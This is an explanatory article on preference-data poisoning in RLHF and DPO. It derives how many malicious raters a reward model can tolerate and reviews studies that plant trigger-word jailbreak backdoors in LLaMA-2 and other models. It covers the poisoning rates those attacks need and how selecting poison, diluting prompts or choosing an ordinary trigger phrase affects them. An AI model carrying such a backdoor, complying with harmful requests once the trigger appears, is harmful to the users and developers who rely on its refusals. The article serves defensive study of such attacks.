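# The tolerable fraction of malicious raters in preference learning and reward modeling

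## How comparisons become a reward, and what a fraction of malicious raters means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A rater, who may be a contractor, a volunteer or an ordinary user, reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Each such judgement is called a comparison, or preference pair. Developers collect many comparisons and use them to train the model towards the kind of answer that raters tend to pick. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one component of post-training, the series of steps that make a raw text predictor useful.

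Some raters may be hostile. A firm could pay contractors to mark down answers that mention a competitor, or a group could open a few hundred accounts on a site where the public votes. Checking their work is hard because a preference has no correct answer to compare it with. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that a strange vote may reflect an unusual taste, so even manual screening cannot reliably find the corrupted ones. Published figures for the share of hostile raters that training can tolerate range from a fraction of one percent to almost half. Much of that spread comes from people counting different things.

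### From comparisons to scores

RLHF has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the language model learns to imitate example answers written by people. Next, a second model, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to score any answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then tunes the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. For scale, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports a team of about 40 contractors and rankings of answers to some 33,000 prompts.

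To build a reward model, engineers take a language model, remove the final layer that picks the next word, and put in a small layer that outputs a single number. Raters never supply such numbers. They only choose, so training has to infer scores from choices, and the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which also ranks chess players and sports teams. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater picks A is

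$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. These chances depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

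Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$, with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

It is close to zero when the chosen answer already scores well above the rejected one, and it grows when the rejected answer scores higher.

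One property of this loss matters a good deal for poisoning. Suppose A currently leads B by two points. A further vote for A is roughly what the scores predicted, and it pushes the gap up with a force of only 0.12, which is one minus the predicted probability. A vote for B pushes the gap down with a force of 0.88. At that moment a single contrary vote outweighs seven votes that agree with the scores, whether the dissenter is honest or not. Training comes to rest when the pushes balance, and they balance when the predicted probability equals the actual share of votes. If a share $q$ of the votes goes to A, the gap settles at

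$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With 90% of the votes, A leads by 2.2 points. With 70% it leads by 0.85. At 50% the lead is gone, and below that B has the higher score. The reward model, in other words, records which side has the majority and how big the majority is. (Real datasets seldom contain the same pair many times over. The balance applies to groups of comparisons so alike that the model scores them in the same way, and "kind of comparison" has that sense from here on.)

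### What PPO and DPO do with the scores

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm used in InstructGPT's third stage and in most of the attack studies. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference copy, usually the SFT model, so PPO maximizes the expected score minus $\beta$ times a measure of the distance from that copy. No human takes part in this loop, so the reward model scores answers that no rater saw. InstructGPT ran it on 31,000 prompts without human labels. If hostile comparisons have raised the score of some type of answer, PPO will move the language model towards it as far as the penalty allows.

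Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train on preferences with a simple classification loss and no reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the target that PPO pursues. For any reward $r$, the best language model $\pi$ under that target has a known form: it is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, and what remains goes straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

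$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right).$$

Each comparison now trains the language model directly, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The distance penalty still applies through the reference model in the formula, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. Since the loss has the same form as before, votes add up the same way in both methods, at least when describing the result that training moves toward.

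### What the fraction counts

"Five percent malicious" can refer to the raters, to their comparisons, or to their comparisons on one subject. On a team of 40 with one malicious member, 2.5% of the raters are malicious. If that person works twice as much as everybody else, nearly 5% of the comparisons are malicious. If that person is one of only two who judge prompts in Danish, around half of the Danish comparisons are malicious. The malicious share of all comparisons is the poisoning rate, which papers write as ε, and the malicious share within one kind of comparison is the local share.

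The labeling interface can further increase the number of corrupted comparisons. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, so one dishonest ranking could add up to 36 corrupted comparisons to the dataset. The InstructGPT loss averages over all the pairs from one prompt, which removes most of the extra influence such a ranking would have. A pipeline that shuffled the 36 pairs in with all the others would not reduce that influence.

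Attacks also differ in the damage they do. In the mildest case, the reward model predicts honest raters' preferences less accurately overall, and the language model improves less than it should have. A steady bias is narrower. The attacker wants one product, opinion or type of answer to do better or worse than it deserves whenever it comes up. Wu and colleagues call these attacks promotion and demotion. Their example of demotion is an attacker who wants a chatbot to withhold vaccine information from people asking about an infectious disease. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as an odd word that ordinary users would never type. For a bias or a backdoor, researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts on which the attacker gets the result they wanted. This rate can be high even when the model behaves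 almost perfectly everywhere else.

Studies also differ in what they let the attacker change. Wu and colleagues let the attacker flip up to B labels, marking the worse answer as the better one, but not change the prompts or answers. This fits a hired rater, who normally judges text that others have supplied. They list fake accounts, malware on users' devices and bribed annotators as possible routes, and note that each is naturally limited by money or numbers. A chatbot user who types a question and then votes on the replies controls the prompt as well as the label, which is enough to place a trigger. Someone who contributes ready-made data controls the prompts, answers and labels. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study such an attacker, who adds invented pairs to an honest dataset and looks for the smallest number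 that will force a chosen behaviour. They also assume that the attacker knows the full training set-up and can find an answer that differs from another in just the way the attack needs, which is more than most real attackers could manage. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, make assumptions about as generous to the attacker, who inspects the finished dataset and then rewrites the answers and labels in up to a fraction ε of its entries however they like. Withstanding 5% corruption by that attacker is therefore a stronger result than withstanding 5% careless clicking.

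### Random errors

Careless clicking is the easy case. Let $p$ be the share of honest raters who pick the better answer of a given pair, and suppose that each label then flips with probability ε, whatever the pair. The better answer keeps its vote with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and gains a vote by mistake with probability ε, so its share of the recorded votes is

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

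*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this mixture as its noise model. The second form of the equation shows that random flips shrink every honest majority's margin over one half by the same factor. With 30% flips, a 70% majority becomes 58%, and the better answer's lead in score drops from 0.85 to 0.32. The better answer keeps its lead until ε reaches one half.

Correcting for flipped comparisons takes more data. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the error of their noise-corrected version of DPO grows by at most a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and falls with the square root of the number of comparisons. To keep the same error bound as with no flips, a developer would need about six times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 30%, and 25 times as many at 40%. The proof covers simplified language models and assumes that the developer knows the flip rate. In practice,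 the developer has to tune the assumed rate.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward can be useful even if the gaps between its scores are wrong. If it ranks all answers in the true order, the language model that is optimal for it outperforms the reference model on the true reward. The paper also covers lopsided errors, which are more common in one direction than the other. Swapping the positions of the two answers reverses the label, so a lopsided error rate is equivalent to an even one at the average rate. The paper's model assumes that the error rate does not depend on the content of the pair.

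Experiments with random errors support the slow decline, although they measure noise in different ways. Replacing a label with a coin toss is half as harmful as flipping it, since the coin is right half the time. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) reports a near-optimal ranking with 30% of outcomes replaced by coin tosses, which is a flip rate of 15% in the formula. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested a reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels made random, 0.757 with half, and 0.532, close to guessing, with all of them. Accuracy fell least on safety questions and more on hard chat and reasoning questions, as one would expect if honest majorities are larger on safety.

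In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), learning followed the same trend even when 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless counterparts, though more comparisons are probably needed before the trend shows clearly. This result is less dramatic than it looks because the labels came from the Bradley–Terry formula itself, which produces most of its disagreements on pairs that are nearly tied. The experiment therefore reproduces ordinary human disagreement, with no malicious raters (ε = 0).

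### Votes against the majority on purpose

An attacker has no reason to err at random. Consider one kind of comparison, and let a share $a$ of the comparisons of that kind come from hostile raters who always vote for the worse answer. The honest remainder, $1-a$, votes for the better answer with probability $p$. The better answer's share of the votes is then $(1-a)p$, and the order reverses once this falls below one half, that is, once

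$$a > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}.$$

When $p$ is 70%, 700 of 1,000 honest comparisons favour the better answer and 300 favour the worse. An attacker who adds 401 votes for the worse answer brings it to 701 votes, so it wins. Those 401 votes are 29% of the new total. The attacker needs only 401 because 300 honest votes already favour the worse answer.

An attacker who can see existing labels before altering them does better still. The attacker can leave the 300 wrong votes alone and flip 201 of the 700 right ones. That leaves 499 right votes against 501 wrong ones, so the threshold for hand-picked flips is $p - \tfrac12$.

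| Honest raters who pick the better answer | Hostile votes needed, as a local share | Hand-picked flips needed, as a local share | Hostile votes as a share of the whole dataset, if this kind is 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44% | 40% | 0.44% |
| 70% | 29% | 20% | 0.29% |
| 60% | 17% | 10% | 0.17% |

We can estimate which row is realistic from how often raters agree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two raters agree when both are in the majority or both in the minority, which happens with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so 72.6% agreement implies a $p$ of about 84%. The threshold for hostile votes would then be 40%. But agreement can vary widely around the average. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier paper on summaries, found that it ranged from about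 65%, when the least proficient raters compared two samples from the same model, to about 85%.

When only 51% of honest raters prefer one answer, a local share of 2% malicious raters is enough to reverse the result. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in full rankings of several items, where an attacker can easily put an item above its near-equals but needs a large effort to dislodge a clear favourite, and connects it with fake reviews. Reversing a near-tie does little harm when the choice is between two phrasings of the same advice, because honest raters hardly cared which won. It can do more harm when the choice is between two brands of the same drug or two candidates in an election, where honest raters may be evenly split and the attacker cares very much.

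The last column of the table explains most of the alarmingly small numbers in this field. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons concern one subject, and 70% of honest votes on it favor the same side. If hostile raters cast at least 286 of those 1,000 votes, or 0.29% of the dataset, they reverse the order on that subject. The same 286 votes scattered at random would add too little noise to notice. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect in a safety dataset for a language model, where flipping 0.3% of the labels gave their attack a success rate of nearly 100%. They chose which labels to flip to make the attack succeed, so the result doesn't show what 0.3% of careless raters would do.

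Routine testing would probably miss this reversal. On the reversed subject, the reward model now matches honest raters 30% of the time, down from 70%. But the subject is only 1% of the data, so overall accuracy falls by just 0.4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues measure how stealthy an attack is by this loss of overall accuracy.

Whether malicious raters can reach a given local share depends on how comparisons are assigned. If a company assigns them at random, raters cannot concentrate on one subject. A group that makes up 5% of the workforce will then judge about 5% of the comparisons on every subject, well below the thresholds except where honest raters are almost evenly split. The group can vote dishonestly only on its target subject and honestly elsewhere, which makes it harder to catch but does not raise its local share. On an open platform, where people bring their own prompts, a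 small group can supply most of the comparisons on the subject it targets.

A trigger is the extreme case. If the secret word occurs in no honest comparison, the attacker's local share is 100% from the first sample, so $p$ no longer matters. The attack's success then depends on how many examples the model needs to associate the word with the reversed preference, and how strongly its training on ordinary prompts counteracts that association. This makes it less surprising that a poisoning rate of 0.5% could be enough to plant a backdoor in a reward model.

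The threshold $1 - 1/(2p)$ is a simplification because it treats each kind of comparison as if it had its own separate scores. A real reward model uses the same parameters for all comparisons, so honest votes on related subjects may help preserve the correct ranking, and hostile votes may affect rankings on subjects the attacker never voted on. The formula therefore gives a rough estimate of the tolerable fraction, and experiments are needed to measure how much these effects change it.

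### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this tolerance by a method's breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must alter to push the method's result arbitrarily far from the original. Changing one value can move the average of $n$ numbers by any amount, so the average has a breakdown point of $1/n$, while the median has a breakdown point of one half.

The usual upper limit is one half, for a reason of symmetry that *Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) sets out in general form. If someone shifts half of a set of measurements upwards by an enormous amount, a person who sees only the result cannot tell which half is genuine. Suppose also that the method's answer must shift by the same amount as the data whenever every measurement shifts equally. Then there is no basis for favouring either half, and the answer will be very far from at least one of them.

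The requirement is essential because, as Davies and Gather note, a rule that ignores the data and always returns zero never breaks down. They also construct a reasonable rule for logistic regression, with a mild penalty on large coefficients, whose estimates stay bounded until nearly all the data is corrupt. This matters for reward models because the Bradley–Terry loss is logistic regression on differences in score. By the classical definition, a reward model that ranked every pair the wrong way round could count as unbroken as long as its scores stayed finite. For rankings, Goibert and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the smallest share of the data that must be altered to move the ranking by a chosen amount, on a scale from no change to complete reversal. In one of their examples, with four items, altering less than 5% of the data reversed more than half of the pairs in a standard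 consensus ranking.

For votes on a single pair, one half is again the limit. If A and B have 50 votes each, swapping their names leaves the data unchanged, so no rule that treats the two answers alike can identify which 50 votes were honest. This also applies to sophisticated methods such as trimmed estimation, which fits the scores to the most plausible part of the data and drops the rest. To do better, a developer needs information beyond the votes, such as who cast them or the right answers to a few comparisons. The limit of one half also assumes that honest raters never disagree. If they split 70 to 30, simple counting fails once 29% of all raters are malicious. The limit applies separately to each kind of comparison, so a method that can withstand corruption of 40% of a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, spread evenly, can still give the wrong result on a subject with 1,000 comparisons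 if 501 of them are corrupted.

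## A trigger-word backdoor planted through a reward model

An attacker who picks a trigger word that no honest rater types casts every vote on the prompts that contain it. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, made the first careful measurement of how many of those votes it takes to corrupt a model. Their paper came out in November 2023, and its models are several generations old. Seven months earlier, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BadGPT*, had planted a trigger in a reward model for film reviews and carried it over into GPT-2, an early language model, where it worked 98% of the time. But they tried only one poisoning rate, 10%, and gave their attacker control of the entire training process, whereas Rando and Tramèr's attacker can do only what a rater does.

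The attacker wants a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak gets a safety-trained model to comply with a harmful request, and finding one usually means trying different wordings until one works. With this backdoor, the attacker adds one secret word to the end of any harmful request and the model complies. Without the word, the model refuses as before, so its developer has little reason to suspect a backdoor.

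### The attack and how the researchers simulated it

The design follows how Anthropic collected its harmlessness data in 2022. A rater writes a message meant to draw a harmful answer out of a chatbot, the chatbot returns two answers, and the same rater picks the better one. A malicious rater ends the message with the trigger and picks the more harmful answer. The attacker therefore controls the prompt and the label, but not the answers. PPO later trains the language model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but at that stage the reward model scores the answers instead of the raters.

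Collecting new human feedback would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr edited Anthropic's published comparisons. They picked a random share ε of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in their training set, added the trigger to the end of each selected prompt, and swapped the labels. They then trained Meta's 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models on this data, first with SFT, then as reward models, and finally with PPO.

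### Corrupting the reward model

Rando and Tramèr tested each reward model on about 2,200 held-out pairs of answers. A pair counted as correct if the model gave the higher score to the answer that the original rater had judged less harmful. They then added the trigger to every prompt and repeated the test.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned comparisons | 7B, ordinary prompts | 7B, with trigger | 13B, ordinary prompts | 13B, with trigger |
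|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

For the smaller model, 212 poisoned comparisons brought accuracy on triggered prompts down from 73.3% to 42.5%. (One passage of the paper gives this rate as 0.05%, which is a misprint: 4,253 comparisons make up 10% of the data, so 212 make up 0.5%. The paper's introduction has a fall from 75% to 44%, which is the average of the two model sizes.)

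An accuracy of 42.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The lowest accuracy to expect is about 26%, because a reward model that ranks 74% of pairs correctly would get only the other 26% right if all its rankings were reversed. Poisoning half a percent of the data moves the 7-billion-parameter model about two thirds of the way to complete reversal. Poisoning 5% moves it about 95% of the way, and going to 10% adds almost nothing.

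Accuracy measures only which answer scored higher, so Rando and Tramèr also compared the size of the gap between the two scores. In a clean reward model, a pair has much the same gap with the trigger as without it. As the poisoning rate rises, adding the trigger to the pairs where the safe answer led by the most makes the harmful answer lead by a wide margin. The trigger in effect negates the score. The size of the gap matters later because PPO responds to it.

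Choosing the poisoned examples carefully did not consistently help the attacker. One variant corrupted only the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness, and another corrupted only pairs within one harmful topic. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, both did worse than random choice, leaving accuracy on triggered prompts at 49.1% and 54.4%. At 3%, both did better, with 29.0% and 30.2% against 38.2% for random choice. Rando and Tramèr describe all three as comparable. Small differences between these figures mean little, since accuracy in the 13-billion column rises slightly between 3% and 4% even though the attacker has added more poison.

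The choice of trigger mattered even less. On the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell along a similar curve with each of six other triggers, including a single symbol, a run of punctuation and a jumble of characters.

### Why accuracy tests miss the backdoor

The figures for ordinary prompts in the table hardly vary between models. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the unpoisoned one has the lowest accuracy on ordinary prompts. With 2,200 test pairs, chance alone shifts accuracy by about one percentage point, and none of the poisoned models falls far outside that range. A developer who looked only at these figures would have no grounds for preferring one model to another.

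A trigger backdoor doesn't lower accuracy on an ordinary test, because none of the prompts contain the trigger, whereas an attack that reverses preferences on one subject lowers accuracy at least slightly whenever that subject appears. Testing on a held-out part of the collected data wouldn't help either. Any triggered comparisons in that part carry the attacker's labels, and a backdoored reward model's predictions match those labels, so the backdoor would slightly raise its measured accuracy. To see the damage, the developer has to add the trigger to the test prompts, which requires knowing the trigger.

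Finding an unknown trigger is possible in favourable conditions. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find the triggers in five LLaMA-2 models with 7 billion parameters. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the comparisons "to ensure strong backdoors", five times the rate at which the attack had first worked. One contestant recovered one trigger exactly and missed another by a single character. The two best entries looked for word fragments whose internal representation differed most between models, which worked because all five models came from the same base model and each had a different trigger. A developer would rarely have such a set of models to compare.

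Detecting such backdoors remains an open problem three years after the original experiment. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, by fine-tuning them on poisoned examples. Most performed about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks, though some deviated a good deal on tests of truthfulness. Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger and kept turning up general-purpose jailbreaks instead. Testing some 24,000 candidates one at a time and ranking them by success recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the true trigger on the list. No method reliably exposed every backdoor. Many of the poisoned models had become unusually easy to jailbreak by other means, which is a useful warning sign.

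### From the reward model to the language model

A corrupted reward model harms users only after PPO has trained a language model on its scores. Rando and Tramèr ran this second stage for language models of both sizes, always with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They then collected each model's answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and used a clean reward model to score how harmless the answers were. They removed the trigger from the prompts before scoring so that only the answers could affect the result.

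Without poisoned data, PPO made the models considerably more harmless than SFT alone had, and adding the trigger word had no effect. With poisoned data, the backdoor was absent at a poisoning rate of 4%, appeared at 5% (about 2,130 comparisons), and became stronger at 10%. The threshold was the same for both model sizes. Rando and Tramèr judged success by whether the scores for triggered prompts dropped visibly below the rest and did not define a success rate, so 5% is the rate at which the effect became clearly visible in their runs.

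On prompts without the trigger, the average harmlessness score held up, but that doesn't quite mean the models behaved normally. In the sample answers that Rando and Tramèr published, both models at the 10% poisoning rate answer ordinary harmful requests with only an ellipsis, which is harmless but would confuse a user. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their PPO runs were fragile and sometimes produced malformed text, and they don't attribute this to the poison.

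Two changes lowered the threshold to 3%. The first was to run PPO over the prompts twice. The 7-billion-parameter model then trained on about 2,550 triggered prompts in total, more than the 2,130 in one pass at 5%, but the backdoor was weaker. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts. The second change was to confine the poison to one harmful topic, which raises the attacker's share of the comparisons on that topic. The trigger then worked well on that topic but poorly elsewhere, so the backdoor was much less universal.

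In a third variation, the researchers added comparisons about helpfulness to both stages, because a model trained only on harmlessness might learn to decline everything. The poisoning rate was again 3%, and the backdoor generalized no better.

Rando and Tramèr also tested models trained with SFT alone, on data with 5% or 10% poison. These models did not acquire a trigger that worked on unseen prompts and topics. Rando and Tramèr conclude that PPO spreads the backdoor from the training prompts to harmful requests in general. In these experiments, PPO raised the amount of poison the attacker needed, but it also made a successful attack more useful to the attacker.

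### Why the final model withstood ten times as much poison

The factor of ten depends partly on what counts as damage at each stage. By the paper's definition, a reward model fails when its accuracy on triggered prompts drops below one half, and 0.5% poison is enough for that. If the standard were near-complete reversal, the reward model's threshold would be between 3% and 5%, close to the final model's. Holding both stages to a demanding standard therefore narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because at 4% the 7-billion-parameter reward model had already reversed most of its rankings on triggered prompts and the language model still refused.

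Rando and Tramèr had expected the second stage, PPO, to be harder to attack because the attacker can't supply or label harmful answers during it. If the model refuses every triggered prompt, the reward model has no harmful answers to reward, however badly the attacker has corrupted it.

A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the language model answers a triggered prompt harmfully with probability $h$ and refuses otherwise, and that the reward model scores the harmful answer $g$ points higher. The expected score is then the refusal's score plus $hg$. If a single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability through $h = \sigma(\theta)$, the expected score rises with $\theta$ at the rate $h(1-h)g$. Only a share ε of the training prompts carries the trigger, so the average push towards harmful answers is

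$$\varepsilon \, h(1-h)\, g.$$

The factor $h(1-h)$ falls from 0.25 when half the answers are harmful to about 0.01 when one in a hundred is, which makes the push about 25 times weaker. Raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 5% makes triggered prompts ten times as common in PPO. It also widens the gap $g$, since more poison makes the reward model more confident in its reversed rankings, so the push grows more than tenfold. Rando and Tramèr give the same two reasons, in words, for why more poison helps the backdoor survive PPO. On ordinary prompts, the reward model rewards refusals. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, there are 199 ordinary prompts for each triggered one. Because the same parameters handle both kinds, some of the training on ordinary prompts probably carries over and makes harmful answers to triggered prompts even rarer.

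Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general result that fits this account, although they weren't studying attacks. Training of this kind is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to the answers that the language model is likely to produce, even if it ranks them all correctly. The speed depends on the variance of the scores, which is $h(1-h)g^2$ in the example above. A reward model can therefore have most of its rankings reversed and still have little effect on the language model if the score gaps are small or one kind of answer almost never occurs.

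Rando and Tramèr's other explanation is that RLHF withstands poison because it already has to cope with noisy labels from raters who disagree, which they offer as a hypothesis. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels in Anthropic's full dataset at 39%. But tolerance for ordinary disagreement relies on an honest majority, and triggered prompts have none. The reward model also learned from those noisy labels, and 0.5% poison was enough to corrupt it. If tolerance for noise were the main protection, it should have protected the reward model first. Rando and Tramèr ran no experiment to separate the two explanations, but the attacker's lack of control over the answers seems better supported.

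That protection depends on harmful answers being rare when PPO begins. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning on unpoisoned data could turn a planted behaviour from almost invisible to common, but not when it had been planted more weakly. DPO does not require the model to first produce the harmful answer itself, and *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) reports successful attacks on it at lower poisoning rates.

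### How far the verdict of robustness holds

Rando and Tramèr call RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attack and suspect that a share of 5% would be impractical for a real attacker. In their experiments, one fairly simple attack failed at 4% and worked at 5%. A better attack might need less. Several features of the set-up also affect the share needed, some in the attacker's favour and some not.

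The assumption most generous to the attacker is that PPO reuses the reward model's training prompts. If PPO had used new prompts without the trigger, the language model would not have been trained on the trigger at that stage, and the reversed scores would not have affected it. Rando and Tramèr call the assumption crucial and base it on Anthropic's practice. But Anthropic also mixed its 137,000 prompts from raters with 369,000 written by a language model. If 5% of the raters' prompts contained a trigger, fewer than 1.4% of the prompts in that mixture would, unless the language model had copied the trigger into some of its own. By the calculation above, diluting the prompts weakens the attack during PPO even though the reward model is just as corrupt.

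Rando and Tramèr also put the poisoned comparisons in the SFT data for simplicity, and they state that the attack works without this step. That may not hold for other models. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on newer models and found that poisoning only the reward model's data, at a rate of 5%, had almost no effect after PPO.

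Nobody in the simulated pipeline checks the data. Rando and Tramèr point out that searching for harmful requests would be useless, because raters write them on purpose when they test a model's safety. Searching for repetition is more likely to work. At a poisoning rate of 5%, more than 2,000 prompts end in the same string, so a count of unusual endings would reveal an odd trigger word. An attacker could choose an ordinary phrase instead, but honest raters might sometimes use it too and vote the other way.

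Other features of the simulation probably made the attack harder than it would be in practice. The answers in Anthropic's dataset came mostly from its own 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model learned from text unlike what the much smaller LLaMA-2 models produced during PPO. In a live pipeline, raters would judge answers from the model under training or a closely related one. A malicious rater could see which requests led it to give harmful answers and write more requests like them. Rando and Tramèr say only that the dynamics might differ.

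The simulated attacker was also less consistent than a real one would be. Swapping a recorded label produces a vote for the harmful answer only if the original rater chose the safe one. If the rater had chosen the more harmful answer, by mistake or because they judged harm differently, the swap produced a vote for the safe answer with the trigger attached. With labels as noisy as Anthropic's, this could have happened in a sizeable minority of the poisoned comparisons. A diligent attacker would read both answers and pick the harmful one each time, so 5% may overstate what they need.

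The attack relies on the same person writing the prompt and judging the answers. Rando and Tramèr mention in a footnote that a developer could give these jobs to different people, which Anthropic had not explored because its simpler arrangement gave good results. If the developer assigned the judging at random, the attackers' share of the ratings on triggered prompts would fall from 100% to their share of the workforce, and honest raters could notice that the same strange word keeps appearing.

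## Direct preference optimization and the half-percent result

In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the language model withstood more poison than the reward model did, probably because PPO can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, so it lacks that protection. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* that poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons is enough to plant a trigger-word backdoor through DPO. They say PPO needs at least 4%, although Rando and Tramèr's standard attack failed at 4% and worked at 5%. The paper first appeared in June 2024 as *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, and Sanderson and colleagues cite it as establishing that DPO is the more vulnerable method.

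### How 212 comparisons did the work of 1,700

Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same 42,537 Anthropic comparisons as Rando and Tramèr, so 0.5% is again about 212 comparisons. They also used the same attack, which adds a trigger and swaps the labels. They trained three models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma) for up to five epochs, or passes through the data.

The harm scores come from answers to 200 test prompts, each rated in two ways. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 (declines the request) to 5 (fulfills it completely). A reward model trained on clean data scored the answers produced with and without the trigger, and the difference measures how much harm the trigger adds.

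Selecting which comparisons to poison brought the figure down to 0.5%. The attacker first trains a model on the clean data, uses it to estimate which comparisons would do the most damage if reversed, and poisons only those. With randomly chosen comparisons, the attack on DPO needed 4% to 5%. The table gives the harm added by the trigger after five epochs, as scored by the clean reward model.

| Model | 0.5%, random | 0.5%, selected | 1%, selected | 4%, random | 5%, random |
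|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 4.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 | 3.57 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 6.27 |

Selecting the poison clearly helps the attacker. At 0.5%, selected poison harmed all three models, while random poison had no measurable effect on any of them. But the claim that 0.5% selected poison matches 4% random poison holds best for Llama 2, where GPT-4's average ratings were 3.42 and 3.43. On Mistral and Gemma, 0.5% selected poison had only about half the effect of 4% random poison. A safer figure is 1%, because at that rate selected poison came close to 4% random poison on Llama 2 and Gemma and did more harm on Mistral.

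The result also depends on long training. After two epochs, Llama 2 with 0.5% selected poison had an average rating of 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random poison. The backdoor became stronger with further epochs and with a smaller distance penalty β.

Even the rating of 3.42 indicates only a partial backdoor. On GPT-4's scale, a 3 means the model engages with the request but produces nothing glaringly inappropriate, and a 4 means the answer contains prohibited material. With 4% selected poison, the average rose to 4.24. An average also doesn't show how many responses were refusals and how many complied fully, and Pathmanathan and colleagues don't report an attack success rate.

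Without a trigger, the attacker had to corrupt far more of the data. On Mistral, reversing 25% of the comparisons, chosen in the same way, had about the same effect as reversing 50% at random, which is enough to cancel out the honest votes. Pathmanathan and colleagues call 25% impractical in a real setting.

### What the reward model was protecting

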